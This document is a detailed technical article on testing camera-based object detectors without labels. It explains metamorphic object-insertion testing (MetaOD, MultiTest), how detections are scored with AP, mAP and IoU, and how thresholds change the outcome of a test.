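# Testing camera-based object detectors by pasting new objects into images

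## What an object detector reports and how it can be tested without labels

An object detector is a program that draws a rectangle around every object it finds in an image and attaches a label such as "car" or "person" to each. Self-driving cars, robots, surveillance cameras and medical imaging systems depend on such programs. Detection is often the first step of a longer process, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, the later steps have no information about that pedestrian.

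Engineers usually check a detector by comparing its rectangles with rectangles that people have drawn by hand. Object-insertion testing doesn't need the hand-drawn rectangles. A tester runs the detector on a photograph, pastes in a new object where it covers none of the existing ones, runs the detector again and compares the two outputs. The rectangles around the original objects should be the same in both.

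### From pixels to a list of boxes

An object detector outputs a list of detections. Each detection consists of a bounding box (four numbers that define a rectangle), a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the set of possible labels before training. Many detectors use the 80 classes of COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn boxes. COCO has a class for buses but not for post boxes, so a detector that uses these classes should report nothing for a post box.

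Suppose a street photograph, 640 pixels on each side, shows a bus, four pedestrians, a bicycle and a post box, and the detector is YOLO26, a current model from the company Ultralytics. In its documented default mode, the model turns the image into 8,400 candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and 80 class scores, about 700,000 numbers in all. Most candidates lie on road, sky or brickwork and have scores near zero. A confidence threshold, 0.25 in the company's online demonstration, removes them.

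What remains still includes several boxes for the same bus, each a few pixels off from the others. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) thins these out. It relies on a measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU): the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. IoU is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical ones. Say one bus candidate runs from 100 to 400 pixels across and from 200 to 400 down, and another of the same size sits 30 pixels further right. Each covers 60,000 pixels. They share 270 × 200 = 54,000 and together cover 66,000, which gives an IoU of 0.82. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit (0.50 in the same demonstration), and repeats the step with the best box still left. One bus box survives, and the final list might look like this:

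| Label | Score | Box (left, top, right, bottom) | What is really there |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.95 | 450, 250, 510, 430 | a pedestrian |
| bus | 0.93 | 100, 200, 400, 400 | the bus |
| person | 0.88 | 530, 245, 585, 420 | a pedestrian |
| person | 0.70 | 25, 290, 65, 400 | the post box |
| person | 0.55 | 410, 260, 445, 370 | a pedestrian |
| bicycle | 0.47 | 250, 420, 370, 500 | the bicycle |
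| person | 0.30 | 600, 220, 630, 310 | a mannequin in a shop window |

The detector has no access to the last column, so its output does not show that two of the "persons" are not people or that the fourth pedestrian has no box.

### Grading the list against hand-drawn boxes

To grade the list, someone has to draw the correct boxes. A detection then counts as correct if its label matches that of a hand-drawn box, its IoU with that box reaches a set level (0.5 is common), and no higher-scoring detection has already claimed the same box. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of hand-drawn boxes that the detector found. Both depend on how far down the list one reads, so the usual summary, average precision (AP), covers the whole list for one class. For the class "person", with four real pedestrians, the count runs as follows:

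| Lowest score included | Detections | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. Recall goes no higher because the detector missed one of the four pedestrians. The area is 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for all classes. If the bus and bicycle boxes are both correct, each of those classes has an AP of 1, and the mAP for this photograph is about 0.90.

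These numbers depend on small choices in the evaluation. A confidence threshold of 0.60 would remove the third pedestrian and lower the AP for "person" to 0.50. An older convention of the PASCAL VOC challenge, which averages the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall, gives 0.682 for the same list. COCO's main score is stricter about position because it averages over IoU levels from 0.50 to 0.95; papers often call it just AP and quote it out of 100. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights* (2026) therefore warns that two AP figures can be compared only when the images and settings are identical. In *RF-DETR* (2025), for example, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues re-ran the medium-sized YOLOv8 and measured 49.3, where its developers had reported 50.2. They suspect that the developers used one form of NMS for the evaluation and another in the working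 program.

### Three designs

Two-stage detectors first find regions that might contain an object, then classify what is in them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known version of this design. A convolutional network reduces the photograph to a feature map, a coarse grid in which each point summarises a patch of the image. A small network then slides over the grid and, at each point, scores how likely each of nine reference boxes (three sizes in three shapes) is to contain an object. A typical map has about 2,400 points, and therefore about 21,600 reference boxes. The second stage takes the highest-scoring regions, as few as 300 per image, assigns each a class and adjusts its edges. Each score depends on a patch of the image 171 or 228 pixels wide, depending on which of two convolutional networks is used, so pixels well outside a small object affect its score. With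 the larger network, the system processed five images a second on a graphics processor.

Single-stage detectors, of which YOLO ("You Only Look Once") and SSD ("Single Shot Detector") are the standard examples, skip the search for regions and predict boxes and classes together in one pass. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) describes an early form of YOLO, which divides the image into a square grid and predicts a fixed number of boxes for each cell. SSD makes its predictions from feature maps of several resolutions, which helps it detect objects of different sizes. Skipping the region search makes single-stage detectors faster, though early ones lost some accuracy. Dense prediction produces many near-duplicate boxes, so most single-stage detectors need NMS. YOLO26 can avoid NMS by using a second output branch, which is trained to give one box per object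 and returns at most 300 detections. According to Ultralytics, this lowers AP by 0.8 points in the smallest version of the model and 0.6 in the largest.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the transformer design with a detector called DETR. DETR also starts from a convolutional feature map. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then combines information from all parts of the map and fills a fixed number of slots, far more than there are objects in a normal picture. Each slot starts from a learned vector, called an "object query", and ends as either a detection or "no object". Every slot can use information from the entire image and from the other slots. During training, an algorithm pairs each hand-drawn box with exactly one slot, and any other slot that reports the same object is penalised. The trained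 detector therefore produces few duplicates and does not need NMS. The first DETR did worse than Faster R-CNN on small objects, and its early successors were slow, but RT-DETR, LW-DETR and D-FINE later made the design fast enough to run in real time.

The main detector families in 2025 and 2026 are single-stage and transformer models. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. The claim is plausible, although they develop YOLO themselves and the 358 million package downloads that Ultralytics (2026) advertises are also a vendor's count. The company released YOLO26 in January 2026, according to its *YOLO26 vs RTDETRv2*. Ultralytics recommends that model for new projects, with YOLO11 as the mature alternative and RT-DETR for users who want a transformer. Transformers have caught up on accuracy. Robinson and colleagues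 claim that the largest RF-DETR was the first real-time detector above 60 AP on COCO. The review *YOLO26* (2026) gives it 59.9, based on a leaderboard branded by Roboflow, where RF-DETR's lead authors work. The two families are also merging. Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, report that the YOLO27 models, which Ultralytics has announced but not released, use transformer decoding in the larger sizes and a conventional convolutional network in the small ones.

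### Testing without the right answer

All of these scores depend on hand-drawn boxes, which take a long time to draw. COCO's validation set has 5,000 images with about seven objects each, or about 35,000 boxes. Ultralytics, which sells a labelling tool, estimates that labelling 1,000 images takes up to half a day. If that means four hours, and the images have as many objects as COCO's, an annotator has about two seconds per box, so the estimate looks low for street scenes.

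Even with more money, a labelled set would cover only the scenes in it. A transit operator who wants to know how well a detector recognises wheelchairs at bus stops needs photographs of wheelchairs at bus stops and someone to label them. Developers also tune their models to the benchmark. Robinson and colleagues argue that recent detectors have overfitted to COCO in this way. They say YOLOv8, for example, does poorly on datasets that differ from COCO in the number of classes or objects per image.

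Software testers met the same difficulty long before. They call a means of deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle, and the lack of a practical one the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen proposed, avoids the problem by checking two outputs against each other. Suppose a programmer has written a sine routine but has no table of correct values. Because sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*), the routine should return the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3, which is about 1.8416. If it returns 0.9636 for the first and 0.9511 for the second, the programmer can tell that it has a fault without knowing the sine of either number.

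A required relationship of this kind between the outputs for related inputs is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, including Chen (2026), divides the procedure into four steps: choose an input, transform it as the relation prescribes, run the program on both versions, and check whether the relation holds. No step needs a human judge, so a computer can test many thousands of pairs.

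The sine routine also shows the method's limits. The programmer cannot tell from the mismatch which of the two values is wrong. A routine that returned 0 for every input would pass. Because computers round numbers, the programmer also has to decide how large a difference to accept as equality.

Under the insertion relation for object detectors, pasting a new object into a photograph, where it covers nothing, should leave the detections of the existing objects unchanged. The unmodified photograph is the original image, and the version with the inserted object is the composite image. If a dog is pasted onto the empty road in front of the bus, the detector should return the same seven detections as before, and ideally one for the dog. If the bicycle is no longer detected, the pair of images is a violation. If the detector still labels the post box a "person" and still misses the fourth pedestrian,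 the test passes, because it only compares the detector's outputs on the two images. The insertion relation has a weaker basis than the sine identity, which is a theorem, because it expresses a judgement about how a good detector ought to behave.

The observation behind this test comes from Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*. They cut an object out of one COCO photograph along its outline, pasted it into another and moved it across the picture in steps of ten pixels, producing about a thousand composite images for a typical photograph. In their opening example, as an elephant is moved through a living room, the detector changes the labels or boxes of objects the elephant does not touch, or stops reporting them. Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to document and explain this behaviour. In many of their images the pasted object partly hides another object, so a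 changed detection may be correct.

Wang and Su turned the same kind of edit into an automatic test, MetaOD, which they described in a 2019 preprint and a paper at ASE 2020, a conference on automated software engineering. MetaOD inserts an object only where it overlaps no existing one, removes the inserted object's detection from the output for the edited image, and automatically compares the remaining detections with those for the original image. Because MetaOD needs only the detector's output, Wang and Su could run it on the commercial services of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft as well as on freely available models.

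## Stating the relation and deciding when two outputs agree

Wang and Su state the insertion relation as a formula. For every object *o* in a set of permitted objects, and every position *C* in a set of permitted positions:

*E*( *d*(*i*), *d*(*i′*) − (*b*ₒ, *l*ₒ, *c*ₒ) ) = True

In words, the detections on the composite image, minus the one on the inserted object, must equal the detections on the original image.

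| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i* | the original image |
| *o* | the object to insert, already cut out of another photograph |
| *C* | a position in the image, and also the act of pasting an object with its centre there |
| *i′* = *C*(*o*, *i*) | the composite image |
| *d*(*i*) | the detector's output for image *i*, a list of detections, each with a box *b*, a label *l* and a score *c* |
| (*b*ₒ, *l*ₒ, *c*ₒ) | the detection of the inserted object |
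| *E* | a check that returns True if two lists of detections agree |

The formula covers every permitted object and position. A tester tries only some of these, so passing tests cannot prove the formula, though a single failing pair of images can refute it.

The inserted object may go only where it overlaps nothing already in the photograph, because even a good detector may rightly stop reporting an object that is half hidden. A tester without labels can locate the existing objects only from the detector's own boxes, so the inserted object may still overlap something the detector never reported, such as the fourth pedestrian in the earlier street photograph. This does not affect the comparison, because there was no detection there to lose.

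### Nothing lost and nothing added

Setting aside the detection of the inserted object, two outputs are equal when every detection on the original image has a counterpart on the composite image and vice versa. A detection without a counterpart is a missed detection if it is on the original image and a spurious detection if it is on the composite. In a self-driving car, missing a nearby vehicle can lead to a collision, while a confident false detection close by can trigger emergency braking. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, which describes MultiTest, a tool that inserts cars into camera images and into the matching scans from lidar, a laser distance sensor.

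A tester can also check one demand without the other. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, give the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. If someone attaches an unrelated region to the image, the program should still report every lesion it reported before: detect(*I*) ⊆ detect(*I′*). The attached region may contain lesions too, so the relation allows the program to report more.

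Other one-sided checks are cruder. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2025) cites a relation for driving systems under which extra noise must not reduce the number of obstacles found in the region of interest. A detector that loses a van but reports a car that isn't there would satisfy it. Rosenfeld and colleagues ranked some of their composite images by how many classes appeared only after the insertion. That ranking detects added classes but not the loss of one of two cars, because the class "car" is still in the output.

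MultiTest uses a stricter relation than MetaOD. It adds the inserted object to the expected output instead of subtracting it from the actual one:

*E*( *d*(*i*) + *g*ₒ, *d*(*i′*) ) = True

Here *g*ₒ is the inserted object's true box, which the tester knows because they placed the object. The detector must now find the inserted object without changing its detections of the others. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes V2XGen, a tool for vehicles that share their sensor data. V2XGen uses the same relation and adds one for deletion. After the tester removes an object, the system must stop reporting it and keep its other correct detections.

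The stricter relation also checks the pasted object, the only one in the image whose correct answer the tester knows for certain. Wang and Su leave it out because a pasted object may blend badly with its background, so the pasting may be at fault if the detector misses it. MultiTest reduces this problem by rendering a three-dimensional car model with the original camera's settings and adjusting its colours to the scene. It also drops the no-overlap condition, so an inserted car may hide part of a car behind it. Gao and colleagues exclude the hidden car from the evaluation only if more than 90% of it is covered. A car that is 85% hidden still counts, although a person might miss it too.

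### Finding the inserted object's own detection

The subtraction in MetaOD's formula assumes that the detector reports the inserted object exactly once, but the formula does not specify how to find that detection. Since the tester knows where the object was pasted, the obvious method is to draw the tightest box around its pixels and take the detection with the highest IoU with that box.

The detector sometimes misses the pasted object, as it did with the elephant at several positions in the living-room images of Rosenfeld and colleagues. A program that always removes the box nearest the pasted object would then delete the detection of a neighbouring object and wrongly record that the detector had missed it. The program therefore needs a minimum overlap between the box and the pasted object, below which it removes nothing.

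At another position, the detector labelled the elephant "chair". If the program looks only for a box labelled "elephant", the "chair" box stays in the list and counts as a spurious detection. MetaOD's relation concerns the other objects, so it makes more sense to remove the elephant's box whatever its label.

The detector may also report the inserted object twice. Non-maximum suppression compares only boxes of the same class, so a pasted dog can be reported as both "dog" and "sheep". Ordinary grading would count the extra box as an error. For the insertion relation, the tester should remove both boxes before comparing the outputs, because neither is evidence about the objects that were there before.

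IoU works poorly when the second box covers only part of the animal. Suppose the dog fills a box of 100 × 80 pixels and the detector draws a 30 × 30 box around its head. The IoU is 900/8,000, or 0.11, although the small box lies entirely inside the large one. A better measure is the share of the detection's area that falls inside the pasted object's box. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the same measure, but to calculate how much of each original box the inserted object covered.

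The safest order is to pair the original detections with their counterparts and then set aside any unpaired box that lies mostly on the pasted object, so that the program cannot delete a box that belongs to an existing object.

MetaOD pastes objects of classes that are already in the photograph, usually close to an existing object, and the detector may draw a single box around both. The program can then count this one mistake as two. Suppose two birds are each 100 pixels wide and equally tall, with a gap of 10 pixels between them. The joint box is 210 pixels wide, so its IoU with the original bird's box is 100/210, or 0.48. At a matching level of 0.5, the original bird counts as missed, and the joint box counts as spurious because less than half of it lies on the pasted bird.

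### MetaOD's criterion: a mean average precision of 100%

*E* cannot require identical values because, as Wang and Su note, boxes can drift slightly from one prediction to the next. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* warns that literal equality therefore produces many false positives.

MetaOD uses average precision to decide how much two outputs may differ. It treats the detections on the original image as ground-truth labels, scores the composite image's detections against them and requires an mAP of 100%. It matches detections to labels by the usual rule for scoring detectors, and Wang and Su give an IoU threshold of 0.5 as an example.

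An AP of 1 for a class means that every original detection has a match on the composite image and that no unmatched box scores higher than the lowest-scoring match. The criterion therefore rules out lost detections but still allows added ones whose scores are low enough.

How AP is computed matters less here than in benchmark comparisons. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012) reports that PASCAL VOC replaced its eleven-point method with the full area under the curve in 2010. Both methods give 1 under the same conditions, so a tester who checks only whether mAP is 100% gets the same result from either.

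### The 2018 criterion: an average overlap

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared the two lists directly. Their program pairs each box on the original image with at most one box of the same class on the composite image, and chooses the pairs so that the total IoU is as large as possible. The score is

*S* = (sum of the IoUs of all pairs) / max(composite detections − 1, original detections)

The "−1" allows for the inserted object's detection, which the program never identifies. Dividing by the length of the longer list lowers the score if boxes have disappeared or extra ones have appeared. *S* is 1 if every box has a perfect match. An image counts as "affected" by the insertion if *S* falls below a threshold τ.

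The text of the paper gives that definition, but the caption of its results table describes τ as the smallest overlap at which two boxes of the same class count as a match. A tester who follows the text compares τ once with an average for the whole image. If τ instead applies to each pair of boxes, as in the caption, one original object without a matching box makes the image "affected".

### One pair of images, scored both ways

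Take a photograph with two cars and a person, into which the tester pastes a dog. The confidence threshold is 0.5.

| Object | Score on original | Score on composite | IoU of the two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| first car | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| second car | 0.55 | 0.48, discarded | – |
| person | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| bicycle | – | 0.52 | – |
| dog (inserted) | – | 0.90 | – |

The second car is a missed detection and the bicycle a spurious one.

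For MetaOD's criterion, the program first removes the dog. The class "car" has two original detections and one match, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and the AP is 0.5. The class "person" has an AP of 1. The mean over the original classes is 0.75, and the pair is a violation. (The eleven-point method would give 6/11 for "car" and 0.77 for the mean, with the same verdict.)

The IoUs in *S* sum to 0.97 + 0.98 = 1.95. The composite image has four detections above the threshold, which leaves three after the "−1", and the original image also has three, so *S* is 1.95/3 = 0.65. The image passes at τ = 0.5 and fails at τ = 0.7 under the definition in the text. It fails at both under the definition in the caption, because the second car has no matching detection.

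If the detector had not reported the bicycle, mAP would still be 0.75. The composite list would have been one entry shorter, but the original list would still have had three entries, so *S* would still be 0.65.

### How thresholds decide the verdict

The second car's score fell by only 0.07, but the car counts as missed because its score crossed the confidence threshold. The first car's score could have dropped from 0.92 to 0.51 without affecting either criterion. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), which proposes an alternative to AP, explains why AP would not change: it depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. *S* uses the scores only to apply the threshold.

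The next table repeats the calculation for other confidence thresholds, on the assumption that neither list has further entries above 0.4 and that the second car's two boxes have an IoU of 0.95.

| Confidence threshold | Missed | Spurious | mAP | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.53 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

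With τ = 0.7, the pair passes both criteria at a confidence threshold of 0.40, fails both at 0.50 and passes both again at 0.60. A report of violations is therefore hard to interpret without the confidence threshold. Gao and colleagues counted only errors with a confidence above 0.5, to exclude trivial faults. This cut-off removes weak phantoms but also creates borderline cases around 0.5.

The choice of τ matters as much. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and calculated the percentage of positions at which the image was affected:

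| Positions and matching rule | τ = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| all positions, labels may differ | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| no original object more than 20% covered | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| no original object covered | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

Only the last row meets the no-overlap condition, and even there the share ranges from 2.4% to 22.4% depending on τ. The table more likely uses the text's definition of τ than the caption's, though the numbers aren't conclusive. In the last row, the share nearly doubles between τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5. Under the caption's definition, this would require many uncovered objects whose boxes moved so far that their IoU ended up between 0.3 and 0.5. Under the text's definition, it only requires images with few objects, where losing one or two lowers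 the average into that range.

The second row shows how much of the effect comes from changed labels. At τ = 0.5, letting boxes match across classes lowers the share from 20.6% to 15.9%, so at nearly a quarter of the affected positions the detector still had suitable boxes and had changed only their labels. At τ = 0.99, labels hardly matter because almost any movement of a box makes the image fail.

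Thresholds have the same effect outside object detection. Valle and colleagues compared the paths of robot arms before and after changes to the instructions or the surroundings, in 9,320 pairs of runs. They counted 7,182 violations with a threshold based on a distance of 0.1 metres between the paths, 4,510 with 0.2 metres and about 2,300 with 0.3. The counts differ this much partly because they chose the distances from the percentiles of a preliminary analysis. They preferred the middle threshold because it agreed best with a separate check of whether the robot had completed its task, and still found other failures. Someone testing a detector on unlabelled photographs has no such check to help choose a threshold.

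### Errors that a single score can hide

Suppose the detector finds both cars in the composite image, with confidence scores of 0.91 and 0.56, and also reports a third car that does not exist. If the false detection scores 0.60, it ranks above a real match, so precision falls to 2/3 at full recall and the AP for "car" is 0.83. If it scores 0.52, it ranks last and the AP stays at 1, so the pair passes MetaOD's criterion despite the false detection.

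This is a known property of AP. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows two outputs with the same AP, one of which has an additional low-scoring false detection. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) gives a more extreme example, an output for COCO's validation images that has a perfect mAP even though correct boxes with a confidence of 100% are accompanied by duplicates at 90%. The problem is limited in benchmarks, because they use AP to compare detectors over thousands of images, but it is more serious when testing whether anything has changed in one particular image.

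A phantom of a new class may have no effect on mAP. Common evaluation programs compute AP only for classes in the ground truth, which here means the classes detected in the original image. Some programs also count the new class, with an AP of 0. In the worked example, where the second car is missing, this would lower mAP from 0.75 to 0.50. If the second car had kept its score, the bicycle would have been the only error, and mAP would have been 1.00 without the bicycle class and 0.67 with it. A tester who reuses evaluation code written for benchmarks should check which rule it follows.

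AP also doesn't measure how well a matched box fits. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) points out that a higher IoU on a detection that is already correct does not change AP. At a matching level of 0.5, a box that shrinks to 51% of its former width still passes. This level suits comparisons with hand-drawn boxes, which are never exact, but Rosenfeld and colleagues call it quite loose for comparing two detections of the same object in nearly the same image. The loose level may be one reason Wang and Su found objects that had appeared or disappeared, but no badly placed boxes, when they checked about 800 images by hand.

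*S* combines the fit of the boxes with the number of errors. Three boxes that have each drifted to an IoU of 0.65 get the same score as the worked example, where two boxes hardly moved and one vanished. The effect of losing an object also depends on how many objects the image contains. If one object in twenty disappears and the others don't move, *S* is 0.95. At τ = 0.7, six of the twenty could disappear and the image would still pass. If one object in two disappears, *S* is 0.5.

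The "−1" causes trouble when the detector misses the inserted object. Suppose it finds both cars and the person, misses the dog and reports the nonexistent bicycle. The composite list has four entries, and subtracting one leaves three, the same number as in the original list. The false bicycle detection offsets the missed dog, and *S* is about 0.97.

### Reporting missed and spurious detections separately

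A tester can avoid most of these problems by reporting missed and spurious detections separately. The program pairs same-class boxes one to one, requiring a minimum IoU, and sets aside any leftover box that lies mostly on the inserted object. It then lists the remaining unpaired detections from the original image as missed and those from the composite as spurious. If either list has an entry, the pair of images violates the relation. For the worked example, the program would report one missed car (0.55) and one spurious bicycle (0.52), with the dog detected at 0.90. This method counts a spurious detection regardless of its rank or class, and gives a missed object the same weight however many objects are in the image.

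This also produces more violations, many of them borderline. A second, lower confidence threshold can filter some of these out. The program would count the car as missed only if no counterpart scores above, say, 0.4 on the composite image, and would apply the same rule to the bicycle on the original. The car, at 0.48, would no longer count as missed. The tester then has to choose and report another arbitrary number, in addition to the first threshold, the minimum IoU and the share of a box that must lie on the inserted object.

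A single mistake can also produce two entries. If a "chair" becomes a "couch", the program lists a missed chair and a spurious couch. The same happens when a box moves so far that it no longer matches. Gao and colleagues count displaced boxes as "location errors" if their IoU is above 0 but no higher than 0.5. They call an object missing only if no detected box overlaps it. This is too lenient in a crowd, because a neighbour's box may overlap the place where a pedestrian used to be, and the lost pedestrian then counts as badly located rather than missing.

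Two lists are also less convenient than one number for ranking images or comparing detectors. MultiTest combines its three error types into a weighted sum, with half the weight on missing objects and a quarter each on false detections and location errors. Missing and false objects count for more the closer they are to the vehicle. These weights reflect a judgement about driving and would need rethinking for a shop camera. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) describes MET-POSE, a tool for testing programs that locate people's joints in images. It reports the severity of each violation and lets the tester set the threshold for failure. A detector test could do the same with the confidence scores of the missed and spurious boxes. Its totals would not be comparable with MetaOD's published ones, which use the mAP criterion and leave out any spurious box that scores below the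 real objects of its class.

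## Making the test image: what to paste and where

A tester needs a composite image before they can compare two outputs. MetaOD makes one automatically. It chooses an object from a stock of cut-outs that resembles something already in the photograph, resizes it, finds a free position and pastes it there. Each of these steps affects how many violations the tester finds and how meaningful they are.

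### Cutting out and choosing an object

Wang and Su used YOLACT, an instance segmentation model, to extract 5,843 cut-outs in 79 classes from 1,000 COCO images. Such a model marks the pixels of each object it finds, so a program can cut out a dog along its outline instead of in a rectangle with grass around it. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the outlines that COCO's annotators drew by hand. Hand-drawn outlines are more accurate, but they exist only for labelled collections. YOLACT works on any photograph, though it may clip a tail or include a strip of pavement, and the mistake then appears in every composite image that uses the cut-out.

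*ObjTest*, a tool for testing the small, medium and large versions of YOLOv5, cuts out objects with Rembg, a program that removes the background of a picture. A person then picks the clean results, because a background remover doesn't separate objects from each other and may leave a rider attached to the horse. A script pastes the cut-out onto a photograph from COCO, PASCAL VOC or the driving collection BDD100K and writes a matching label file. *ObjTest* therefore starts from labelled photographs, whereas MetaOD can start from unlabelled ones. *ObjTest* can also remove an object and fill the hole with an image-repair network called LaMa, or put a different object in the same place.

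MetaOD drops the smallest 90% of its cut-outs. The figure of 5,843 must be the count before this step, because 1,000 COCO images contain only about 7,000 objects. Roughly 580 cut-outs remain, an average of seven per class. The filter makes sense because a dog 30 pixels wide looks blurred when enlarged to 120, while a large cut-out shrinks without visible damage. But it also reduces variety. The same few dogs appear repeatedly, so if one has a ragged outline, the flaw recurs in many composites.

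MetaOD inserts only objects of classes already in the photograph, so it won't put an elephant into a living room. Without such a restriction, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs with a generated object of a randomly chosen class. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, then classified whether each new object suited the scene. Their classifications matched for 73,929 images, of which 64,879 (88%) were classified as out of context.

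MetaOD compares the cut-outs of a suitable class with the objects of that class in the scene and picks the cut-out with the closest average hash. An average hash is a short code for the pattern of light and dark in an image. The usual version shrinks the image to 8 × 8 grey cells and writes 1 for each cell brighter than the mean and 0 for each cell darker than it. The difference between two images is the number of positions, out of 64, at which their codes differ.

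A version with only four cells shows what the code can and can't detect:

| Cut-out | Brightness of the four cells | Mean | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| van in sunlight, bright roof | 220, 200, 90, 70 | 145 | 1100 |
| the same van at dusk | 66, 60, 27, 21 | 43.5 | 1100 |
| van with a dark roof | 70, 90, 220, 200 | 145 | 0011 |

The hash gives different codes to the two vans with different roofs, and would often do the same for a car facing left and one facing right. It ignores colour, and it gives the same code to the van in sunlight and the van at dusk because it compares each cell only with the mean of its own picture. MetaOD's selection therefore favours objects with a similar shape and shading, but a van photographed at dusk can still be pasted into a sunny street.

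MetaOD then scales the cut-out to the average size of the same-class objects in the photograph. This works for a row of parked cars seen from the side. But in a view along a street, the cars might be 240, 80 and 40 pixels wide, with an average of 120. A pasted car of that width would look right twice as far away as the nearest car, and three times too wide next to the farthest.

The last step copies the object's pixels into the photograph without rotating the object or blurring its edges. All other pixels keep their values, as the insertion relation requires. The disadvantage is a hard edge around the object. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who pasted in the same way, suspect that such abrupt edges are rare in the photographs used to train detectors.

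### Finding a position

MetaOD's placement rule, guided insertion, puts the new object close to an existing one without touching it. Wang and Su compared this rule with random positions on all eight of their detectors:

| Placement | Composite images | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| guided | 14,850 | 2,529 | 17.0% |
| random | 14,850 | 1,454 | 9.8% |

Wang and Su list 14,850 synthetic images, which could be the total for both schemes or the number for each. The counts for individual detectors suggest it is the number for each. Each scheme makes insertions in multiples of ten, so two equal batches would add up to a multiple of 20. For seven of the eight detectors, the listed count is not a multiple of 20, so it can't be the sum of two equal batches. If 14,850 were the total, both percentages would double, but guided insertion would still find 74% more failures than random placement.

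Guided insertion is therefore the better choice for finding many failures with a limited number of images. It is less useful for estimating how often a detector fails, because it is designed to favour difficult positions. Some of the gain may also come from the joint boxes described earlier, where the detector draws one rectangle around both the old object and the new one. These are still mistakes, but they reflect the familiar difficulty of separating neighbouring objects in crowded scenes.

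In the main experiment, Wang and Su used 500 background images and produced 282,820 composites by guided insertion. If they tested each of the eight detectors on every background, they made about 71 composites per background for each detector, or about ten for each object in a typical COCO image.

#### Moving the object while the failure persists

After a failure, MetaOD moves the inserted object closer to the centre of the scene and runs the detector again, repeating this for as long as the failure persists. This step is modelled on delta debugging, a method programmers use to simplify an input that crashes a program. If a 1,000-line file causes a crash, delta debugging removes part of the file, runs the program again and keeps the shorter version if the crash still occurs. Repeating this may reduce the file to the two or three lines that cause the crash.

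Wang and Su report that 21.9% of the objects reached the centre. This percentage leaves out objects that never moved, so the share among all failures is lower. A failure that persists all the way to the centre doesn't depend on one particular position, which makes it more interesting to a developer. A failure that ends earlier is harder to interpret, because MetaOD stops at the first position where the failure disappears, and it might return at the next one. In the living-room images of Rosenfeld and colleagues, detections disappeared and came back as the elephant moved.

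Wang and Su report 292,206 synthetic images, of which 282,820 are guided and 9,386 are relocated. They counted a relocated image only if the detector still failed on it, so a failure rate calculated from the overall total includes 9,386 images that could not have passed.

#### Trying every position

Rosenfeld and colleagues paired photographs from COCO's 2017 validation set at random, discarded pairs in which the object to be moved was too large or too small, and tried every position on a grid rather than searching for failures. For an object of 300 × 200 pixels in a photograph of 640 × 480, their ten-pixel step gives 1,015 positions (35 × 29) and their five-pixel step gives 3,933.

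A full scan shows where in the picture an insertion causes trouble, and its percentages don't depend on a rule that favours certain positions. But it is slow. The strongest detector in the 2018 study needed 1.83 seconds per image on the graphics card of the time, so for one pair of photographs the coarser scan would take about half an hour and the finer one about two hours. Current detectors are much faster, but a tester who pays a commercial service for each image still has reason to try fewer positions.

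To check the insertion relation, the tester also has to discard the positions where the object covers something.

#### Searching with the detector's own errors

MultiTest, the tool for cameras combined with lidar, uses the detector's output to guide its search. It tries up to five positions for each car and keeps a composite image only if the weighted sum of the detector's errors rises. That image then becomes the background for the next car, up to three cars in total. Gao and colleagues compared this search with random positions on the road in 200 driving scenes. The four systems that draw boxes in the camera image missed an average of 80 objects with the search and 56 with random placement. For the one system that uses only a camera, the figures were 90 and 75.

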